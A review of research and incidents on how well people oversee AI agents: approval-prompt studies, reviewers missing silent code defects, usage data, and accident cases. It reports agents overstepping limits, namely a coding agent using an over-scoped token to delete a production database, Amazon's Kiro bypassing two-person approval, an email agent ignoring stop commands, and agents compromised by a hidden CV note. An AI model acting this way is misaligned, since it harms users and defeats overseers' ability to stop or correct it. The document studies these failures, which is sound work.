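A prompt can also leave out the information a person needs. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The d′ values below are calculated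 from the approval rates.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.4 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.6 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.8 |

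With more information, people became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but only 20 people used each prompt, and the difference from the full log could be due to chance. The fuller prompts also took longer. At 100 prompts a day, a developer would spend about 55 minutes on the version that stated the consequence, compared with 27 on the short description.

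Bad requests made up 39% of the total in Yan's experiment and half in the one by Hossain and colleagues, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, in some cases after more than 50 others. The testers also had coding to do, whereas the other participants only judged requests. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and monitor automation less well when they have other tasks, so both differences would be expected to make the testers do worse. The people, commands and screens also differed, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed. Developers usually face rare dangers while doing another job, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in those two respects.

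### Silent defects in finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review an agent's work after it has finished. The researchers gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the code, and the programmer could read it, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent. Programmers could hand in the code only after it passed an automatic check, which the researchers warned covered only basic functions.

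Each round had three tasks. The agent's code was correct in one, visibly failed the check in another, and had a defect that the check missed in the third. One task was to add up members' bills, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

In the first round, the programmers found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). The researchers then showed them how their first three solutions had done, and in the second round they found and fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). They went beyond the compulsory check in more than 90% of these tasks in both rounds, so they improved by checking better rather than more often. The share of tasks in which they tested something relevant to the requirements rose from 50% to 63%.

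One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. The feedback may therefore have taught people to expect planted defects, which would help them less in ordinary work. Practice may also have helped, but everyone received the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Programmers who rated themselves as beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Fix rates varied widely by type of defect. Programmers fixed the billing error 75% of the time, but only 8% fixed code that wrongly merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began.

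Programmers' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix one (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so this does not show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Programmers also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they dealt with the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by how much they typed could therefore misjudge them.

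A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). People may relax as soon as the agent gets something right, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and three more successes would have raised the rate to 36%. Overall, programmers did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

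### Judging an agent's tests

Developers can also ask an AI system to write tests for its code, but then they have to judge the tests. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten assertions each. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true, in this case about a function's result. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, much lower than in the approval experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues. The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

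The programmers took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 when they accepted one. They didn't have to repair anything, so the extra time went on judging. But suspicion may have caused the extra time, rather than the other way around. Ten other programmers who talked through their reasoning mostly looked for a counterexample after they already suspected a mistake.

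Programming experience did not predict accuracy in this experiment, unlike in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. This experiment had the larger sample, which gives some reason to doubt that general experience is enough. Explanations in plain English did not help either. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

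### Finding errors in an agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a log. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In the most common error, which happened six times, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants also found the logs long and repetitive.

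The second study tested shorter summaries of finished runs. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks rather than the designs may explain these differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake such as misreading a price.

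In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary log with a new display that combined the checklist and the full log. Each person judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary log. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

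The new display saved time, but the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly only because people accepted more of the correct answers, two of which they had rejected with the old display. The researchers had filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. This may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

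### Where people did well

In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight people checked 40 runs by AI agents. They told the agent how to fix a mistake in 33 runs and missed an error in five. They typically compared the final screenshot with what they wanted and, if something was wrong, went back through the run step by step. In three of the five runs where they missed an error, they saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself later. The participants had time, a clear idea of the right result and plenty of errors to find.

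People can also avoid harm without identifying its cause. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines manipulative web designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Its 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, an agent from OpenAI, doing eight others. They avoided ten of the 16 designs more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. For the ticked boxes, the avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80%. But they reported noticing fewer manipulative designs when supervising.

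Participants succeeded mostly by stopping the agent at the first unexpected action, for example when it skipped the terms and conditions. Their success was partly due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it was the most careful of the six agents they had tested. Participants also lost nothing by stopping a recording, and the study did not measure how often they would have interrupted a harmless run. A developer who stopped an agent at every surprise would catch some unfamiliar problems but might get little work done.

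### Not looking, looking in the wrong place and misreading

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the clearest account of how reviewers fail, because the researchers recorded what each programmer tested. Their counts imply this breakdown of the 43 silent defects that remained unfixed:

| What the programmer did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
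| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Saw evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Only six of the failures occurred because the programmer did not look any further. Failing to look further is probably more common outside the laboratory, since these programmers were wearing eye-tracking glasses and knew that the check was incomplete. Many of Anthropic's testers may not have read the dangerous command at all, although a record of their approvals cannot show whether they did.

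Interrupting people with an alert may help some of those who are not looking for problems to notice them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job applicants. Very few people who had seen only a general warning at the start reported anything unusual afterwards. More did so when an alert interrupted their work, but still only a minority. Technical specialists did no better than other participants. The study measured what people said they noticed, so it does not show how many would have stopped the agent.

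In 28 of the 43 failures, programmers looked at evidence that could not reveal the defect. They reran an example that already worked, asked the agent to check its own code, or tested for some other fault. People who accepted a wrong answer from Magentic-UI because its plan looked reasonable made a similar mistake. Critical thinking could help, because it includes asking what result would show that the code is wrong. In the billing task, testing a charge and an equal refund would show this, but a programmer has to understand how refunds should work to think of that test.

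Misreading is different because the person already has the evidence. Programmers misread it in four of the 15 first-round cases where they had produced evidence of the defect, but in only one of 20 such cases in the second round. That suggests people can get better at interpreting test results, at least when they have recently learned that the agent makes hidden mistakes. The programmers who judged assertions also had the evidence on the screen, in the form of the function, its description and the assertion, but still accepted about half of the incorrect assertions. They needed to work out what the assertion meant, perhaps by trying an example that could prove it wrong, and a louder alert would not have helped them do that.

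## Usage records and incident reports from deployed systems

Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and were protecting code that was not their own. Records of ordinary use avoid both problems and cover far more people, but they seldom show whether a person was right to click.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but a high approval rate alone does not prove it.

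Suppose five of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A reviewer who refused only those five would approve 99.5%, more than real users do. Now suppose two developers each refuse 30 prompts, giving both an approval rate of 97%. One reads every command and refuses all five dangerous ones, plus 25 that are unnecessary or clumsy. The other refuses 3% at random and has an 86% chance of approving all five dangerous ones. To tell the two developers apart, we would need to know which prompts they refused, or at least how long they looked before answering.

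The figure for plans shows that people do object, but plans and commands are hard to compare. A plan contains many choices to disagree with, and rejecting it is an ordinary way of asking for changes. People also see the plan before the work starts, whereas they see dozens of commands during it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Concentrating on the plan is sensible if the agent follows it, but a plan to move a database won't show that one command points at the live copy.

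The settings people choose are more worrying than the approval rate. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts bypassed. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts people still saw, so it excludes actions the agent took without asking.

Anthropic had earlier put the approval rate at 93%. People may have become less careful since then, but the agent may also have improved, or the mix of users may have changed.

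Anthropic also examined outcomes by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is more relevant, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it is.

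### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users approve less and interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that rose to more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

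Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to active monitoring, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often as new users but still let 91% of turns run without interruption.

Part of the rise in interruptions may come from users turning approvals off rather than from extra vigilance. A user who must approve each command can refuse a bad one, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once that user turns approvals off, interrupting is the only way to stop the same command.

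Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

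The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which left little to monitor. The longest turns matter more for oversight. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The records don't show whether anyone was watching the screen.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, suggests that people make most of their corrections after the agent stops. Users interrupted only 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code turns, depending on how they were working. They interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts when corrections sent after a turn had finished are included. This is consistent with interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers talked more about reviewing than about watching. Later correction can help with code that someone can still change,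 but not with a deletion.

Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but in *SWE-chat* the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The mix of tasks may explain the difference. An agent that asks at the right moment spares its supervisor from having to notice the problem, but neither dataset shows whether the agent asked at the right moments.

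Knowing the subject seems to help people recover when something goes wrong. Anthropic looked at sessions that hit trouble, such as a failed test or a frustrated user. Among these, 4% of novices' sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% of experts' sessions. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. "Expert" means someone who knows the task, so an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert on a script for reconciling accounts.

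However, a model rated each user's expertise from the transcript of the same session, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session in which the user's corrections worked would therefore tend to score well on both expertise and success, so the real effect of expertise may be smaller than it appears.

### Who caught the errors in three X-ray experiments

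Usage records rarely show who found a mistake. For *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message between one scientist and a team of AI agents during three experiments, totalling more than 50 hours, at an X-ray facility in New York. A lead agent passed work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew live plots. Afterwards, AI models identified from the messages who had first caught each corrected error.

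| Experiment | Errors corrected | First caught by the scientist | By the lead agent | By the specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 17 (20%) | 41 (47%) | 29 (33%) |
| 2 | 162 | 14 (9%) | 66 (41%) | 82 (51%) |
| 3 | 143 | 26 (18%) | 69 (48%) | 48 (34%) |

The scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors, or about 15%. Agents often corrected their own earlier statements, and excluding those self-corrections raises the scientist's share to about 20%.

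The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the scientist saw when a result made no physical sense, much as the fruit-fly researchers hoped to do with their plot of leg movements. In the third experiment, the agents were supposed to be able to take measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw from the plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. A specialist agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure.

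Errors that nobody caught are missing from the table, so the 15% is not a detection rate. Many of the corrections were minor, and between 32% and 41% needed no fix beyond changing a mistaken belief. Luthra and colleagues built the system they studied, and one expert paying close attention during scarce instrument time is not a typical supervisor. Still, the scientist contributed something useful without watching every step, personally repairing only one of the errors and leaving the rest to the agents.

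### How far deployed agents run before a person steps in

Some organisations avoid the need for fast oversight by limiting how much agents do on their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had built 86 agent systems in use or on trial, in fields such as finance, technology and healthcare. Of the 60 who answered a question about independence, 68% said their agent ran for fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. By comparison, one user message in a Claude Code session triggered about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

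The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had set these limits deliberately. One agent that investigated faults in a live service could only read data, so it wrote a report and an engineer made the repair. Two thirds of the systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, which was often still faster than the people who had done the work before. Such teams had made the intervention window so long that reaction time hardly mattered.

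The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, so the limits may well be looser today. It also did not measure how many errors people caught when they intervened, and an "intervention" could be anything from a careful review to a glance at the answer.

### What 695 incidents have in common

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of breakdown between people and AI systems. One incident can belong to several types. They counted chatbots and voice assistants as agents, and they called an incident low-autonomy if a person was involved in each thing the system did. Three of the types correspond closely to steps in the supervisor's job.

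| What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Someone could see the failure, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |

Most of the unnoticed errors happened in systems that did little on their own. The consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report containing invented academic references to an Australian government department. Plenty of people had time to check the references, but an outside academic found the inventions after publication. The references were silent defects, as was a login function written by Lovable's coding agent that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the fault.

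Of the 60 late discoveries in the table, 54 involved high autonomy. Autonomy probably does take away people's time to react, but this pattern follows partly from the definitions. A system counts as highly autonomous when it does a lot between one point of human involvement and the next, and those are the systems that can finish something harmful before anyone can intervene. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what the public record contains, not how common each failure is, and they draw no conclusions from differences in the numbers.

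An approval step can fail when an automated system has permissions that bypass it. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took on the elevated access of the engineer who had assigned it a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. No second person had the chance to object when Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

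There is some evidence that supervisors could have caught more failures from the logs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. In an hour-long run that matched the study's medians, the agent would go wrong after about 11 minutes, and the failure would become visible about 40 minutes later. In theory, a person who knew which line of the log to read would have had time to step in, but the researchers did not test whether people would find that line.

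### A database deleted in nine seconds

The nine-second deletion used earlier to illustrate the intervention window happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a software startup. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. When it hit a problem with its credentials, it found an access token the company had created for managing web domains. Nobody at PocketOS had realised that the token also allowed deletions on the live system. The agent used it to delete the storage volume holding the company's production database, along with the backups.

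TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the startup's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single request erase a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

The earlier calculation generously assumed that a developer could save the data at any point in the nine seconds. At PocketOS, a single request did the damage, so stopping the agent after it sent that request might have changed nothing. A confirmation step, a token with narrower permissions or backups stored elsewhere would each have helped more than a faster reaction from the developer.

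PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. The Verge advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot's own account of what it did.

### An email agent that would not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was unable to stop an AI agent by messaging it from her phone. She had asked OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer, to sort through her overfull inbox and to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Yue quickly noticed, understood what was happening and decided to intervene, but the agent carried on even after she sent it several messages telling it to stop. In a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), she wrote, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb."

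One of her screenshots in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows that she stopped the agent by killing all the processes on the computer. By then, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue had tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She suspects that her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to save space and can lose instructions. If she is right, her test was a reasonable precaution but could not have revealed the fault, because the practice inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

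Yue's stop messages also travelled through the same channel as her ordinary instructions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found this in other incidents too, and describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. Killing the process worked because it did not depend on the agent following an instruction, but Yue had to go to another room to do it. The button in Article 14 of the AI Act would need to work in the same way and be within reach.

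### Uber in Tempe: failing to notice

Accounts of AI incidents often rest on social media posts. Official accident reports can show much more precisely which step failed, because investigators have recordings, wreckage and legal powers.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 final report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so failed to predict her path. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid braking for false alarms. The car alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact.

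The driver had spent much of the trip glancing at a phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

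Uber introduced the one-second delay to address false alarms, a choice that was defensible only if the driver was watching the road. But the driver was relying on the car, which had handled almost everything by itself.

A better alert might not have been enough. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a fatal Tesla crash in which the driver used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual warnings and six audible ones. A driver can watch the road without holding the wheel, so this doesn't measure attention, but it does show how easily a person can get used to a warning.

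### Air France 447: failing to understand

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots noticed immediately, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls within seconds. He then pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it flying. The plane hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

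According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French investigation bureau, the airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. At one point the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never mentioned it and apparently never realised that the plane had stalled. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half into the emergency and could not work out what was happening either.

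The aircraft's stall warning made this harder. When the measured speed fell very low, the computer treated the reading as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose enough to restart the warning, so lowering the nose seemed to the crew to cause the alarm.

The BEA also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Bainbridge had warned of this kind of failure in 1983. But the crew had minutes to respond, which is not very short by the standards of this field, and their take-over time, measured in the first seconds, would have looked excellent.

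### The Boeing 737 MAX: assumptions about deciding and acting

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing too steeply upwards. Faulty sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the problem as a familiar kind of fault and correct it quickly. It expected them to respond in four seconds, according to a 2020 report by the US House transport committee. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

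The NTSB explained in 2019 why the assumption was too optimistic. Boeing had tested something like a simple reaction, which was how pilots responded when MCAS moved the tail. It had not tested the sensor failure that could cause that movement. On the accident flights, the same bad sensor reading also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to diagnose which of several alarms pointed to the real problem while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

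Making the right decision was not always enough to regain control. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using, as Boeing's instructions said. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to bring the nose back up, but could not move it, probably because of the force of the air at high speed. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Knight Capital: failing to stop

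On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital began sending out a large number of unintended orders. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a new type of order triggered an old function that did not register when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling.

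Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its trading system, which sent more than four million orders in that time while trying to fill 212. The firm lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute.

Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but did not know the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old function then started on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the whole system from the market, which was the only action that did not require a diagnosis.

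Knight's staff also had a chance to notice the error before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning it. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

### Events too fast for anyone

People at Knight had 45 minutes in which to respond. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), by Neil Johnson and colleagues, examines market events too fast for people to respond to. They searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for crashes and spikes in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day.

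The events were much more frequent at durations below about a second. Even a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds to realise that a king is in check, and the researchers interpret the increase as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. Other researchers have instead blamed market rules and a particular kind of large order. Whatever the cause, nobody could understand one of these events before it ended, although a trader who had only to press one key might just react to the slowest. Any protection, such as an automatic trading halt, therefore has to be in place beforehand.

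### Stanislav Petrov's five minutes

People sometimes catch an automated system's mistakes. In the best-known case, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that the warning was false.

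Petrov told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that he had about five minutes to decide whether the warning was real. An American missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but the Soviet leadership needed most of that time to choose a response. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the recently deployed warning system. People watching other sensors saw no missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

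Petrov asked what a real attack would look like and whether the evidence fitted, the kind of check the 737 MAX pilots had no time to make. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, he had only one question to answer, and he could wait a few minutes without making anything worse.

However, an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night. Petrov later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. He had no power to launch anything, and others might have questioned the warning if he had passed it on. Most of the story comes from interviews he gave many years later.

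### What incident files leave out

The public heard about Petrov only in the 1990s. Most successful interventions attract even less attention, because when someone refuses a bad command, there is no accident and nobody writes a report. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was using, and landed safely. Investigators reconstructed that flight in detail only because of the crash.

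Incident files record failures but not the dangerous actions that people stopped, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Suppose that in one year AI agents attempt 10,000 dangerous actions and people stop 9,500 of them. In another year, agents attempt 600 and people stop 100. The files would show 500 failures in each year, although supervisors succeeded 95% of the time in the first and 17% in the second. The files also lack a count of total use, so a rise in incidents could mean that supervisors are getting worse or that more people are using agents.

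Even the records of failures are incomplete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 entries that their search had passed over in two databases, and found 23 that belonged in their study. At that rate, they missed around 230 incidents in those two databases alone. Many more never reach a database, since companies have little reason to publicise mistakes that outsiders didn't notice. Spectacular and puzzling failures are more likely to get in, which may make supervisors look worse than they usually are.

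A company that runs agents could keep better records by logging the dangerous actions people refused as well as those they let through. Anthropic already has a collection of this kind, with 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped its instructions. An employee refused some of these actions and someone flagged the others afterwards, but Anthropic has not published how many belong to each group. Those numbers would give a rough estimate of how often people catch such actions during real work, but the estimate would be too high because the collection leaves out any action that nobody flagged.

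## Whether critical thinking carries over to new settings

Stanislav Petrov rejected a missile warning after asking what a real attack would look like. A company could try to teach its supervisors the same habit with a critical thinking course, but this works only if they still question evidence months later at work, on subjects the course didn't cover and without reminders. Psychologists call this carryover transfer, and they have argued about it for more than a century.

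### How researchers measure critical thinking

Most of the evidence consists of test scores. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal uses multiple-choice questions to test inference, assumptions, deduction, interpretation and the strength of arguments. In an inference question, the test taker might read that a town opened a bus lane in May and that bus use was up 10% in July. They then rate the claim that the lane caused the rise on a scale from "true" to "false", with "insufficient data" in the middle. The expected answer would be "insufficient data", though someone who knows a lot about buses might reasonably choose "probably true".

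The questions come under five headings, but Robert Bernard and colleagues analyzed 60 sets of scores in 2008 and found that the questions mostly measure one general ability. The California Critical Thinking Skills Test is also multiple choice, and it follows the definition of critical thinking that Facione's panel of experts agreed on.

The psychologist Diane Halpern's test describes everyday situations and asks each question twice. People first answer in their own words, then choose from a list. Answering in their own words is closer to what supervisors do, because a developer reading an agent's log has to think of the right check without a list of options.

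Critical thinking scores have some connection with life outside the test. Heather Butler reported in 2012 that people who did better on Halpern's test had experienced fewer avoidable misfortunes, from late fees to more serious trouble. The correlation was −0.38, so scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in misfortunes. In a later study, Butler and colleagues found that critical thinking scores predicted such events better than an intelligence test did. But people reported their own misfortunes, and a correlation doesn't establish that teaching people to score higher would prevent any of these events.

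Slate Star Codex's blog essay *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) jokes that science has established that critical thinking is the ability to score highly on the Watson-Glaser test. A course can raise scores by making people better thinkers or by making them familiar with this kind of question, but only better thinking would help them supervise an automated system.

### What courses and college add

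In 2015, Philip Abrami and colleagues published the largest synthesis of research on teaching critical thinking. They began with 867 results from studies up to 2009 and kept the 341 based on a standardised test and a comparison group. On average, the taught groups scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than the untaught groups (g = 0.30).

An effect of that size would move an average student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a Munich research group's review of the synthesis, expresses the same effect as about a 60% chance that a student who took the course would outscore one who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect.

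Suppose that half of all reviewers catch a certain defect, and that catching it depends entirely on critical thinking. If the whole gain from the course carried over to their supervision work, about 62% would catch it afterward. That would be useful, but nearly four in ten would still miss the defect, and assuming that the whole gain carries over is very optimistic.

The results also varied a lot. In 80 of the 341 comparisons, the taught group did worse than the untaught one, and Abrami and colleagues could not explain why those courses failed. For graduate students and adult learners, who most resemble working supervisors, the average effect was not significantly above zero. But it was also not significantly different from the effect in other age groups, so there may only have been too little data to detect a benefit.

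Teaching seemed to work better when it included realistic problems or discussion, especially discussion in which the teacher asked the questions. Courses that combined both with individual mentoring had an average effect of 0.57, though this figure rests on only 19 results. Mentoring by itself made little detectable difference. Course length did not significantly affect the results, which is encouraging for employers who can spare only two days for training. But if a few hours do as much as a whole term, part of the gain may come from learning how to answer the test.

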